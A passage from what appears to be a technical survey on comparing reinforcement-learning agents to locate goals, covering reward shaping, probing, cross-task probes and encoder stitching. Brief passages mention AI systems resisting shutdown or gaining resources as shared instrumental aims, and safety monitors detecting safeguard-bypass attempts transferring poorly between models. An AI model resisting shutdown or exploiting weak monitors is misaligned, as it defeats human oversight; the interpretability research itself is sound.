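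DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, since DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO learns from its current behaviour. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from its current behaviour as PPO does. They used a smaller labyrinth and retrained the other two agents on it. The SARSA agent grouped states by symmetry, as DQN did, which suggests that the learning objective is the main cause.

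The difference also appeared in Pong and in a pole-balancing task, though less clearly. In pole-balancing, both algorithms grouped states by action, but only DQN also gave mirror-image states more similar activations.

Training the blue and purple agents with the same algorithm removes the most obvious version of this problem, but the algorithm can still interact with the reward. If PPO groups boards by best action, the blue agent will group them by the best move toward the blue key and the purple agent by the best move toward the purple key. When the keys' positions are independent, the two groupings will be largely unrelated, like the rows and columns above. This difference could then dominate the later layers. It would result from the agents' goals without showing where either network stores its goal. Repeating the experiment with a value-based algorithm would help identify any part of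 the difference that depends on PPO.

The colour-swapped boards suggested earlier would make the groupings match again, but they might remove too much of the difference between the agents. The purple agent's task on a swapped board is exactly the blue agent's task on the original. If training had treated the two colours alike, the agents' activations could match everywhere except in the first few layers, where the networks process the colours. Comparing the activations would usefully show where "blue" and "purple" turn into "target" and "non-target", but not how either agent represents the aim of reaching the target, because that representation would be the same in both and cancel out.

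The choice of algorithm also affects what an agent can reuse. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, then gave them new output layers and moved them to another game. Across the six possible transfers, earlier training raised DQN's average score in five, although one gain was only 0.01 points, and lowered PPO's in five. DQN's largest gain came in Breakout, where earlier training on Space Invaders raised its score from 4.15 to 5.45. The layouts of those two games are symmetric in the same direction. Earlier training on Space Invaders lowered DQN's score from 11.78 to 5.89 in Pong, whose layout is symmetric in a different direction.

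These results are correlational and come from three seeds. Halvagal and colleagues did not test whether making PPO learn the symmetries would improve its transfer. Still, when one agent's encoder doesn't work for another agent's reward, researchers should consider the algorithm as an explanation before attributing the failure to goals.

Even a single network can group positions differently when the prompt changes. Halvagal and colleagues described a small labyrinth in text to a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B. The model grouped positions by best move regardless of how the description was worded. It also grouped them by symmetry when the prompt presented the labyrinth as a tree, but not when the prompt listed the connections in random order. Anyone comparing two language models would therefore need to give both the same prompts, in more than one format.

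### Where each agent spends its time

An agent that merges states learns an average over them, and the average depends on how often it visits each one. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability that an agent will observe for a move from one merged category, $\phi_1$, to another, $\phi_3$. For a finite set of states it is

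$$\Pr\{\phi_1 \xrightarrow{a} \phi_3 \mid \omega\} = \sum_{s\,:\,\phi(s)=\phi_1} \omega(s)\,\Pr\{s \xrightarrow{a} \phi_3\},$$

where $\omega(s)$ is the share of its visits to the category that the agent spends in state $s$.

Suppose both gridworld agents merge two squares near a doorway. Stepping right from the first square always leads into the next room, and stepping right from the second always hits a wall. If 80% of the blue agent's visits to these squares are to the first one, it will learn that stepping right works 80% of the time. If only 20% of the purple agent's visits are to the first square, it will learn that stepping right works 20% of the time. The agents would have different models of the same doorway, even though they share an environment and have merged the same squares.

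The dependence on visits disappears if the merged states all have the same chance of leading to any given category, as bisimilar states do. But trained networks merge states approximately, and maximising reward does not require them to merge only bisimilar states.

The natural control is to train both agents on the same experience. A researcher could pool recordings of blue, purple and random play, and train each agent on the whole pool with its own reward. This is straightforward for DQN, which learns from stored experience, but PPO needs fresh data from its own policy. For PPO, starting episodes at random squares could partly even out how often each agent visits each square.

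Agents trained on the same experience can still learn different things from it. The blue and purple agents are rewarded at different moments, so training will adjust their networks most strongly around different states. The agents may also become less skilled, because an agent that learns only from recordings can't make its own mistakes and correct them.

The SARSA experiment is slightly reassuring, because the source of the data affected the grouping of states less than the learning objective did. But its agents all had the same goal and started from random positions, so they probably covered the labyrinth more evenly than a blue and a purple agent would cover the gridworld.

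### Different rewards with the same best behaviour

The opposite error occurs when agents have goals and the comparison shows nothing. One way for this to happen is that two rewards look different but call for the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of such rewards. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add

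$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies stay the same. They also proved that this is the only kind of added reward with that guarantee, unless one knows more about the environment.

The proof is short for an episode of $T$ steps. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything in between cancels, so the discounted total of the extra rewards is

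$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't influence the potential of its starting state, so if every final state has a potential of zero, the total extra reward is the same whatever the agent does. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes this condition on final states. Without it, a positive potential on the purple key would add reward on the last step that no later step subtracts, which would make it a real reward for fetching purple keys.

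For a small example, take a corridor of three squares with a blue key on the last one. Reaching the key earns 1 point and ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Give the first square a potential of 1, the second a potential of 2 and the last a potential of 0. Stepping from the first square to the second now earns $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$. Taking the key earns $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$. The table shows the best discounted total available after each move:

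| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| First square: towards the key | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| First square: into the wall behind | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Second square: towards the key | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Second square: back to the first | 0.81 | −1.19 |

Moving towards the key is still the best choice on both squares, by the same margins as before, even though the shaped reward appears to punish the agent for taking the key. The only change is that each value has dropped by the potential of its square.

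Comparing two agents trained on these rewards could lead to either kind of error. If they are DQN agents, their outputs will differ by up to 2 points, and a researcher may mistake this for a difference in goals. If they are PPO agents, and the researcher ignores the part of the network that estimates values, the comparison may find no difference. That result would be correct, since both agents have the goal of fetching the key, but it would give the researcher no candidate location for that goal.

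Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes the difference in values look even less meaningful. It shows that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose value estimates start out equal to the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two learners are indistinguishable by their behaviour. In these cases, the difference in rewards amounts to a different starting point for learning, which is the sort of variation the seed baseline is meant to measure.

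Deep networks may not follow the theory exactly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees still hold under common features of modern training, such as stored experience and rescaled rewards. Shaping also changes how an agent explores during learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this effect depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the other rewards it receives. Two agents could therefore have the same best policy but visit different states while learning it, which is the doorway problem again.

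Rewards outside the shaping family can also lead to the same behaviour in a particular environment. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to reproduce a gridworld's reward, which was 1 when the agent reached a goal block and 0 otherwise. The agent covered the block when it reached it, so the network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. When the researchers removed the block by hand, the network output about 1, even though the agent had not reached the block.

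Agents trained on the faulty reward scored almost the same as agents trained on the true one, even on boards with two goal blocks, where the faulty reward's outputs were badly wrong. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the board contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, the faulty reward would lead an agent to that object, while the true reward would not.

An agent that seeks goal blocks and an agent that seeks their disappearance have very different goals, but on ordinary boards both could run the same computation, so comparing their activations there might show no difference. Researchers can address this by including boards where the best move depends on which of the suspected goals the agent has, both in training and in the comparison, but this only works for goals that somebody has thought of.

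### Aims that both agents share

Subtraction also removes any goal that two agents share. The blue and purple agents, for example, both have a reason to avoid the ball, and whatever represents that aim is probably similar in the two networks. A researcher who subtracts what the networks share, assuming it is only a model of the world, will discard part of each agent's goal.

Some shared aims come from the structure of the task. In Brown and Young's mazes, every agent earned 1 point for reaching its target and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. An agent that wandered for the full 200 steps would lose 20 points, or about 2 after discounting. Speed therefore affected an agent's score at least as much as the object did, and it mattered equally for the agent that sought red crosses and the one that sought blue rings. All the agents also had to find their way around walls. Comparing any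 two of them would probably cancel out both aims.

Avoiding walls is an instrumental aim, meaning one that helps with some further goal. Instrumental aims are especially hard to detect by subtraction because they can be useful under almost any reward. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because researchers worry that advanced systems might resist being switched off or try to gain resources, since doing so would help with many different goals. If several agents had all learned such an aim, the comparison would count it as something they share and miss it.

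One control is to train another group of agents that have no reason to adopt the suspected aim. For ball avoidance, these could be blue agents that aren't penalized for touching the ball. Comparing them with ordinary blue agents would isolate the effect of the penalty. Each suspected aim needs its own group with several seeds, so testing many aims takes a lot of training. Some aims can't be removed at all because the task requires them, as when an agent has to avoid walls to fetch a key.

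Training on many goals makes the problem worse. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes later pursued more of the objects they met. Two agents with long and varied training might share most of their goals and differ only in the last few.

Shared goals can also cancel when agents receive a signal for the current task. If both agents have learned to reach a door, visit every room and collect keys, each network may represent all three goals, and most of that will cancel in the comparison. It is better to compare one agent with itself, on the same board with two different signals. Only the signal differs, and there is no need to match up two networks. But this shows only how the agent responds to the signal, so it would miss anything the agent pursues regardless of the signal.

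### Predicting which goal a reward will produce

All the comparisons above would be easier to interpret if researchers knew in advance what goals the agents were likely to have. Knowing the reward isn't enough to predict those goals, as the agent that headed for the corner of its maze shows. Brown and Young developed latent policy gradients, a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its whole training history.

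The agents trained with PPO on targets with 12 combinations of colour and shape. Twelve agents had one training stage of 3 million steps. Copies of these agents then trained for a second stage on another target, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Further training runs, many of which added a distractor object that earned no reward, brought the total to 298 agents. The preference tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. An episode could also end with the agent reaching neither object.

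The method describes each agent by a vector $w$ of just ten numbers. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ controls how quickly each colour or shape gains value and how far training on one spills over to another. The predicted chance of reaching object $A$ before object $B$ is

$$\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To predict an agent's preferences, the method simulates each stage of its training in order. If a stage has a target with features $\phi_g$ and value $v_g$, and no distractor, its effect when training converges is

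$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^\top\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi_g.$$

This raises the value of the target's features until the target's value reaches $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is another fitted number. The second stage starts where the first one ended, so earlier goals still affect it.

The method fits one set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. In 87.7% of cases with a clear preference, it correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The figure was 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the episodes that ended at neither object. The method's error on their main measure was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for giving all three outcomes equal chances. Fitting scores separately to every agent and object would give an error of 0.092, but that takes 7,152 numbers and requires the test results in advance.

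When Brown and Young used only the last stage of training, the error rose to 0.204. Ignoring the order of the stages barely mattered, with an error of 0.153. In a harder test, they fitted the method only to single-stage agents and used it to predict the preferences of two-stage agents. The error was 0.185, about half the error from assuming equal chances.

The fitted numbers give an estimate of how much of a goal two agents would share. Assuming for simplicity that $w$ starts at zero, training an agent on red crosses gives a red cross a value of 1.43, a black cross 0.99 and a red diamond 0.42. The cosine similarity between this agent's $w$ and that of an agent trained on black crosses is 0.78, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction. For an agent trained on red diamonds, the similarity is only 0.35. So a researcher using these mazes would do better to vary the target's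 shape than its colour. However, $w$ summarises behaviour and may not correspond to anything in the network's activations.

Distractors offer another way to make the goals differ. With a distractor in the maze, each simulated step of training changes $w$ in the direction

$$(1-p_g)\,S^\top\phi_g - p_d\,S^\top\phi_d,$$

where $p_g$ and $p_d$ are the chances of reaching the target and the distractor. If the agent almost always reaches one or the other, $1-p_g$ is close to $p_d$, and the direction becomes $S^\top(\phi_g-\phi_d)$. Any feature that the two objects share then drops out. On boards with a blue key and a purple key, the agents should learn little about keys in general and a great deal about colour, which supports the design of the key example.

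In the same calculation, swapping the target and the distractor reverses the direction, so the blue and purple agents in this model learn exactly opposite goals. If each network stored its goal as a single feature, the two features might be the same except for their sign. The similarity measures ignore sign, so the two networks could look identical under them even though this training separates the agents' goals the most.

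Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, with one algorithm and one kind of network, so we can infer little about other systems from their fitted numbers. The two-object test is easy to reuse, and a researcher could give it to the blue and purple agents before looking inside either network.

### What experimental design can repair

Researchers have the most control over the assumption that the agents differ only in their goals. Training all the agents with the same algorithm on the same pool of experience removes many unrelated differences, and training more agents with altered rewards can help measure the rest.

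Different rewards aren't guaranteed to produce different goals, but comparing the agents' behaviour, preferably in several environments, can expose many of the cases where they don't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain in general terms why combining behaviour from multiple tasks leaves less ambiguity about the reward behind it. Two agents that behave the same way on every ordinary board may behave differently on one with an object that destroys the keys. Even if they agree on every board tried so far, another board might still reveal a difference.

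Researchers can also make the agents share a model of the world, but this fix can remove the differences that the comparison is meant to find. The most reliable ways to get agents to represent the same facts are to give them common objectives or to make them predict each other's rewards. Subtraction deletes any goal the agents have in common. Similarly, a purple agent that has to predict blue rewards may develop a feature for "blue key within reach". If the blue agent steers by the same feature, subtraction will cancel it, and the residue won't contain the feature it was supposed to reveal. The best compromise is probably a small stake in the other agent's reward, of the kind that made the boats cost-observable.

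No choice of rewards or training data can ensure that a network represents a goal in a separate place. An engineer could add a special input that specifies the target, but would then know where the target was specified without comparing agents, and the network might still pursue something else. With an ordinary network, a researcher can only train the agents and then test whether changing the suspected location changes what they pursue.

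## Probing one agent for what another was rewarded for

Probing tests one named variable at a time, whereas a similarity score compares everything in two layers at once and can't show whether two agents differ in how they represent keys, walls or the ball. In cross-task probing, a researcher trains probes for the same variables in agents with different rewards. For example, the researcher might check whether a probe can locate the purple key from the activations of an agent that was rewarded only for blue keys.

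### Building the comparison

The researcher starts by choosing variables. Some describe the environment, such as the agent's own position, the walls and the ball. Others relate to the goal, such as the position of the rewarded key, the number of moves needed to reach it, and the agent's next subgoal. As with the similarity measures, every agent then runs on the same boards or recorded histories, while the researcher saves the activations $h$ of one layer. A linear probe for a number such as the key's column is

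$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b.$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, never the agent's own weights, and the probe's score comes from boards that it has not seen.

The next subgoal needs more care because it depends on the agent as well as the board. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, they probed for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. They could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode. When two agents receive the same recording, the later moves are those of whoever made it, so the researcher should pause the recording, let each agent play on from that point, and label the moment with what that agent does.

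Accuracy also needs a correction for guessing. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses

$$\frac{\text{acc}-\text{maj}}{1-\text{maj}},$$

where $\text{maj}$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. If no key is in view 80% of the time, a probe that detects whether one is in view with 90% accuracy scores 0.5. The same work also trains probes on random play, to separate what a network represents from where the agent's own behaviour takes it.

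### Retraining a probe or carrying it over

Suppose a probe can be used to read the blue key's position from the blue agent's activations. One way to test the purple agent is to train a new linear probe on one layer of its activations, using the blue key's true positions as labels. If the new probe works, that layer contains the key's position in a form that a linear probe can read.

The other way is to reuse the blue agent's probe. The researcher fits a map $M$ from the purple agent's activations to the blue agent's on the same boards, then applies the probe to the result. This is meant to test whether both agents represent the key's position in a corresponding form. But if $M$ can be any linear map and is fitted by least squares, the researcher learns little more than from retraining the probe. The resulting probe, $w^\top M$, is the best linear predictor of the blue probe's output from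 the purple agent's activations, so reusing the blue probe amounts to training a new probe on the purple agent with the blue probe's outputs as labels.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) showed how permissive such a map is. They built two artificial representations of the same eight hidden variables and trained five probes on one of them. A map between the full representations carried over a probe for another concept, outside the reach of those five, with 98.9% accuracy. Their alternative aligns only the directions that the five probes use. It carried over concepts within the probes' reach with 99.1% accuracy, but the outside concept with only 51.9%, about chance. So if an alignment uses only probes for walls and the ball, a blue-key probe may fail to carry over even though the purple agent represents blue keys.

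Restricting $M$ to rotations and reflections makes the test stricter. If the purple agent stores the blue key's position at a tenth of the blue agent's scale, the carried probe's output will shrink to about a tenth, while a retrained probe would work perfectly. A gap between the two results therefore suggests that the agents share the information but not its scale or arrangement.

In real networks, how well a probe transfers depends on the concept. Lee and Kondor moved safety monitors from one language model, Qwen, to another, Mistral, without any labels for Mistral. AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, barely changed for sentiment (from 0.975 to 0.972) but fell from 0.974 to 0.669 for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

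A probe may also fail to transfer because the two networks represent a variable at different depths. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted activation maps for 42 pairings of seven language models. Matching each layer to a blend of the other model's layers worked better than matching it to one. A researcher should therefore check the purple agent's other layers before concluding that it doesn't represent the blue key's position.

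### The two-by-two table

For the key example, the comparison has four cells. These scores are invented:

| | Probe for the blue key's position | Probe for the purple key's position |
|---|---|---|
| Blue agent | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Purple agent | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Looking at one row can mislead. The blue agent's scores differ by 0.30 and the purple agent's by only 0.10, perhaps because blue keys stand out more against the floor. To cancel such effects, average the two cells where the key matches the agent's reward, and subtract the average of the other two:

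$$\frac{0.90+0.85}{2}-\frac{0.60+0.75}{2}=0.20.$$

This removes any advantage that one colour has in both agents and any advantage that one agent has for both colours. Each cell should be an average over several agents, so the researcher can compare the 0.20 with the seed baseline.

If all four scores are high and equal, both agents track both keys. The key positions are then part of the agents' shared model of the world, and whatever makes the agents go to different keys must be elsewhere. If all four scores are equally low, the agents may be using something simpler than position, such as a reaction to any key in the next square.

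If the probe for each key's position works only in the agent that seeks that key, the agents resemble the red and green agents on their two lakes. The blue agent's record that the blue key is two squares to the left describes the board, not the agent's goal. An agent that lost points for touching blue keys would need the same information to avoid them, and tracking the ball is useful to both agents, though neither seeks it. Selective decoding therefore shows that the key's position is relevant to the agent, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids the key.

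A third possibility is that both agents represent both keys equally well but use those representations differently. The blue agent's controller might respond to the blue key's position and ignore the purple one's. The four scores would be equal, because a probe reads activations and not the weights that act on them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in synthetic tests that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it. To detect a difference in use, a researcher has to change the activations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* describes a test that shifts the activations along the direction a probe found and compares the effect with that of an equally large shift in a random direction. Changing the blue key's represented position from left to right should turn the blue agent around and leave the purple agent's move unchanged.

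On boards with several keys of each colour, a probe can test for the goal more directly by predicting which blue key the agent will fetch next. Unlike the keys' positions, this choice depends on the agent. If the probe predicted it better than a probe for the nearest blue key, that would show that the activations contain part of a plan.

The columns of the table also assume that agents pursue what they were rewarded for. An agent rewarded for black crosses in the mazes of Brown and Young might instead track crosses of any colour. If the probe's training boards contain no crosses of other colours, the researcher can't tell this from the probe's score. The researcher can find out by testing the probe on boards with red crosses and black rings.

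### What a probe has to beat

A high probe score means little without baselines. When the agent sees the whole board, the observation already contains the position of every key, and a network without memory can only rearrange that information or lose some of it. If the observation gives each key colour its own grid of zeros and ones, a linear probe on the raw observation will find both keys perfectly. A score below that baseline would then be the informative result, because it would show that the blue agent had discarded or scrambled the purple key's position.

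Probes on a network's activations can outperform probes on the raw observation when the variable takes some computation, such as the number of moves needed to get around the walls to a key. Bush and colleagues' probes for planned moves far outperformed probes on the raw Sokoban board, but the Craftax probes for the agent's current goal did no better than probes on raw observations.

The next comparison is with untrained networks of the same design, like the random networks that Meng and colleagues used as a baseline. If the trained blue agent scores no higher than these networks for the purple key's position, its training probably did not make that position easier to read.

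A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the activations represent the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control labels to measure this. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network, or MLP, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which the paper calls selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss on the real task.

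For the gridworld, a researcher could randomly assign each square the row and column of another square, keep the assignments the same across boards, and train the probe to predict the coordinates assigned to the key's square. This works only if the probe predicts coordinates, because if it picks the key's square from a list, shuffling the squares' labels doesn't change the task's difficulty.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this one's design. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the representation helps. Control labels are still a common check, though, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

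### Two navigation tasks in the same rooms

The closest published example of cross-task probing is *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022). Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues trained agents in simulated rooms to find a named object, such as a bowl, or to reach given coordinates. They then made all the agents follow the same routes, recorded by a person who explored the rooms and deliberately bumped into things and doubled back. Trained agents seldom make such mistakes, so their own routes would have given the probes few examples of them to learn from.

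One variable was whether the agent could reach a nearby spot without hitting an obstacle. In the better of the two object-finding agents, the probe's predictions for the spot straight ahead correlated with the truth at 0.45, well above the figure for the untrained version. In the coordinate-seeking agents, probes predicted reachability in every direction, but they also did so in untrained networks. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that this came partly from a sensor that gave the agent its distance and direction to the target. If the distance has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the spot behind it is reachable. Without the untrained networks for comparison, it would have seemed that training had taught both kinds of agent about obstacles.

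Dwivedi and colleagues also tested which units mattered to behaviour by fixing them at their average values. In the object-finding agent, fixing the ten units most useful for predicting whether the target was visible made its routes much less efficient. Fixing 50 units chosen at random, or 50 that predicted reachability, had a smaller effect. In a coordinate-seeking agent, fixing 50 reachability units had almost no effect. That agent seems to barely use the reachability information that a probe can decode from it, although other units may have carried the same information.

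The study doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Only the coordinate-seeking agents had the extra sensor, and the better one succeeded in 93% of episodes, compared with 46% for the better object-finding agent. The study also used probes made of many decision trees, which can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe can.

### The same reward with a different shortcut

Even agents with the same reward can differ in what they represent. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to reach an invisible target in the corner of a maze. They kept the reward the same but varied the probability $p$, between 0.1 and 0.8, that a shortcut was open in a given episode. In the other episodes, a pink wall blocked the shortcut. Agents trained with a lower $p$ therefore saw the pink wall more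 often but had fewer chances to use the shortcut.

Liu and Borisyuk scored each unit in the agent's memory layer, instead of training probes, by how much its average activity at each location differed between open and closed episodes. Early in training, the agents that saw the wall most often had the highest scores. By the end, the agents with more access to the shortcut scored higher. Agents with $p$ of at least 0.3 took the open shortcut nearly every time, while those with $p = 0.1$ took it about half the time. By the end of training, how strongly an agent represented the wall depended more on whether it used the wall to choose a route than on how often it saw it.

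This supports treating selective decoding as a sign of relevance. It also shows that a feature can be more relevant to one agent than to another without being a goal of either. For example, if the blue keys tended to lie behind doors, the blue agent might represent doors better than the purple agent does.

Liu and Borisyuk also measured how much the layer's activations differed between approaches to the shortcut and approaches to the ordinary entrance. This separation grew with training, but more skilled agents also choose different routes and so see different things. To control for this, they replayed one agent's actions through all the networks. The separation still grew with training, but the differences between agents with different $p$ shrank or disappeared, so some of the apparent effect of the training environment had come from what each agent saw during the test. But they warn that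 fixed recordings can weaken representations that an agent forms when it acts for itself. It would therefore be sensible to fill in the two-by-two table twice, once from shared recordings and once from each agent's own play.

### Beliefs and plans in a language model agent

More recently, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes to study goal-directedness in a single agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, a text picture of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole grid and wrote out some reasoning before each move.

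The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and more crowded, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe might therefore find a key's position in a model whose instructions give it no reason to pick up the key.

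To test whether the model represents the layout of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to take the model's activations and a square's coordinates and classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. An MLP probe was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe never exceeded about 39%. They conclude that the model represents a coarse map in a non-linear form. But the MLP had 1,024 hidden units, about as many as the one that memorised random tags so well in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, and the study reports no tests of this probe with an untrained network or control labels. The probe may therefore have learned some of the map in its own training instead of decoding it from the activations.

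The map was most sensitive to the goal, but it also marked other squares as the goal. On 11×11 grids, the probe labelled the true goal square correctly 83% of the time, but only 15% of the squares it labelled "goal" were correct, so it marked five or six squares as the goal on a typical grid. These false positives may come partly from the probe's training, which repeated examples of rare types of square until they were as common as the others and so reduced the relative penalty for false positives.

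Reasoning changed what the probes could decode. The table, which combines figures from the paper and from the Arghal and colleagues conference poster, compares activations just before the model began to reason with activations just before it answered:

| What the probe had to decode | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of all squares | 75% | 60% |
| Goal square | 83% | 56% |
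| Agent's square | 85% | 55% |
| Wall squares | 68% | 68% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The last row comes from a different probe, which predicted the next ten moves all at once. It predicted sequences of up to four moves better from activations after reasoning. For five or more, it did better with the earlier activations, although it got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get them right about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from a broad picture of the grid towards choosing the next move. Anyone comparing two language model agents should therefore probe both at the same stage of their reasoning. Otherwise, one agent may seem not to represent the goal's location when it has only finished using it.

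Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's wrong moves on the real grid were optimal on the map decoded from the model. On average, 58% were, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. However, the figure was 88% on fairly open grids and 37% in mazes. Open grids often have two optimal moves out of four, so a faulty map would match a wrong move by chance more often on them.

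Finally, they tested whether the decoded information controlled the model's moves by copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and the best move was different. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the positions and layers where the probes had found the goal's location. Replacing them at every layer at once did change it, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer.

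## Stitching and frozen transfer between agents

A probe can show that the blue agent's activations contain the purple key's position, but not whether an agent could use that information to fetch the key. Stitching tests this more directly by joining the blue agent's encoder to the purple agent's controller and observing which keys the combined agent fetches. If encoders hold only a model of the world and controllers hold the goals, the combined agent should fetch purple keys.

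### Joining an encoder to another agent's controller

Let $\phi_A$ be the blue agent's encoder, $\psi_B$ the purple agent's controller, and $T$ a map between them. Given an observation $o$, the stitched agent's action is

$$a = \psi_B\big(T(\phi_A(o))\big).$$

The map is necessary because two networks rarely store the same fact in the same units. Without the map, the controller of the rescaled costly-fuel boat would receive the cheap-fuel agent's estimate unchanged and steer exactly as the cheap-fuel agent does, so the goal would seem to have been transferred with the encoder.

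For trained networks, researchers fit the map on anchors, which are pairs of observations that they treat as the same situation. If $(o_i, o_i')$ is the $i$-th pair, they choose a matrix $R$ and a vector $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big\lVert R\,\phi_A(o_i) + b - \phi_B(o_i')\big\rVert^2.$$

The test is stricter with an orthogonal map than with an affine one, because $R$ can only be a rotation or reflection rather than any matrix. The same is true for a carried-over probe. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella et al., 2023) showed that simple algebraic fits can translate between separately trained networks.

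The choice of anchors can determine the result. Suppose each agent's encoder outputs only the position of the key that its own agent wants, and the two keys' positions are independent. If both agents see identical boards, the blue key's position doesn't predict the purple key's, so the best map outputs the same average position every time and the stitched agent's controller gets no information about where either key is. If the purple agent instead sees each board with the colours swapped, the two encoders' outputs correspond perfectly. The stitched agent will then fetch blue keys on ordinary boards, even though its controller came from the purple agent. A test of where the goal is represented should therefore use identical boards as anchors.

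### Racing cars with a speed limit

The main experiments with agents use CarRacing, a game in which the agent sees a car from above and drives it round a randomly generated track. *Zero-Shot Stitching in Reinforcement Learning using Relative Representations* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stitching method called R3L. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) introduced another, called SAPS.

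R3L describes each observation by the cosine similarity between its activations and those of each anchor. Rotating all of a network's activations leaves these similarities unchanged, so two networks can produce nearly the same list of similarities without a map between them. However, the controller has to learn from these lists from the start. SAPS works on ordinary agents after training by fitting an affine map to the anchors. To collect anchors, the researchers replayed the same actions in two versions of the game or recoloured the images.

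Some agents trained on tracks with different grass colours or a more distant camera. Others trained on green grass with a change to the task. The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations when an encoder from the ordinary green game was stitched to controllers from several kinds of agent. The last column gives the average score of the controller's original agent under standard training.

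| Controller's training | Change from the ordinary green task | No map | R3L | SAPS | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random seed only | 175 ± 304 | 781 ± 108 | 822 ± 62 | 829 |
| "Scrambled" | Actions in a different order | 106 ± 217 | 781 ± 126 | 846 ± 66 | 879 |
| "No idle" | No "do nothing" action | 213 ± 201 | 824 ± 82 | 781 ± 72 | 889 |
| "Slow" | Reward and episode length | 148 ± 328 | 268 ± 14 | 764 ± 287 | 996 |

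The first row is a seed baseline for stitching. Without a map, the score drops sharply even when both halves come from agents with the same task and reward, so this drop is not evidence that the agents have different goals. SAPS recovers nearly all of the original score.

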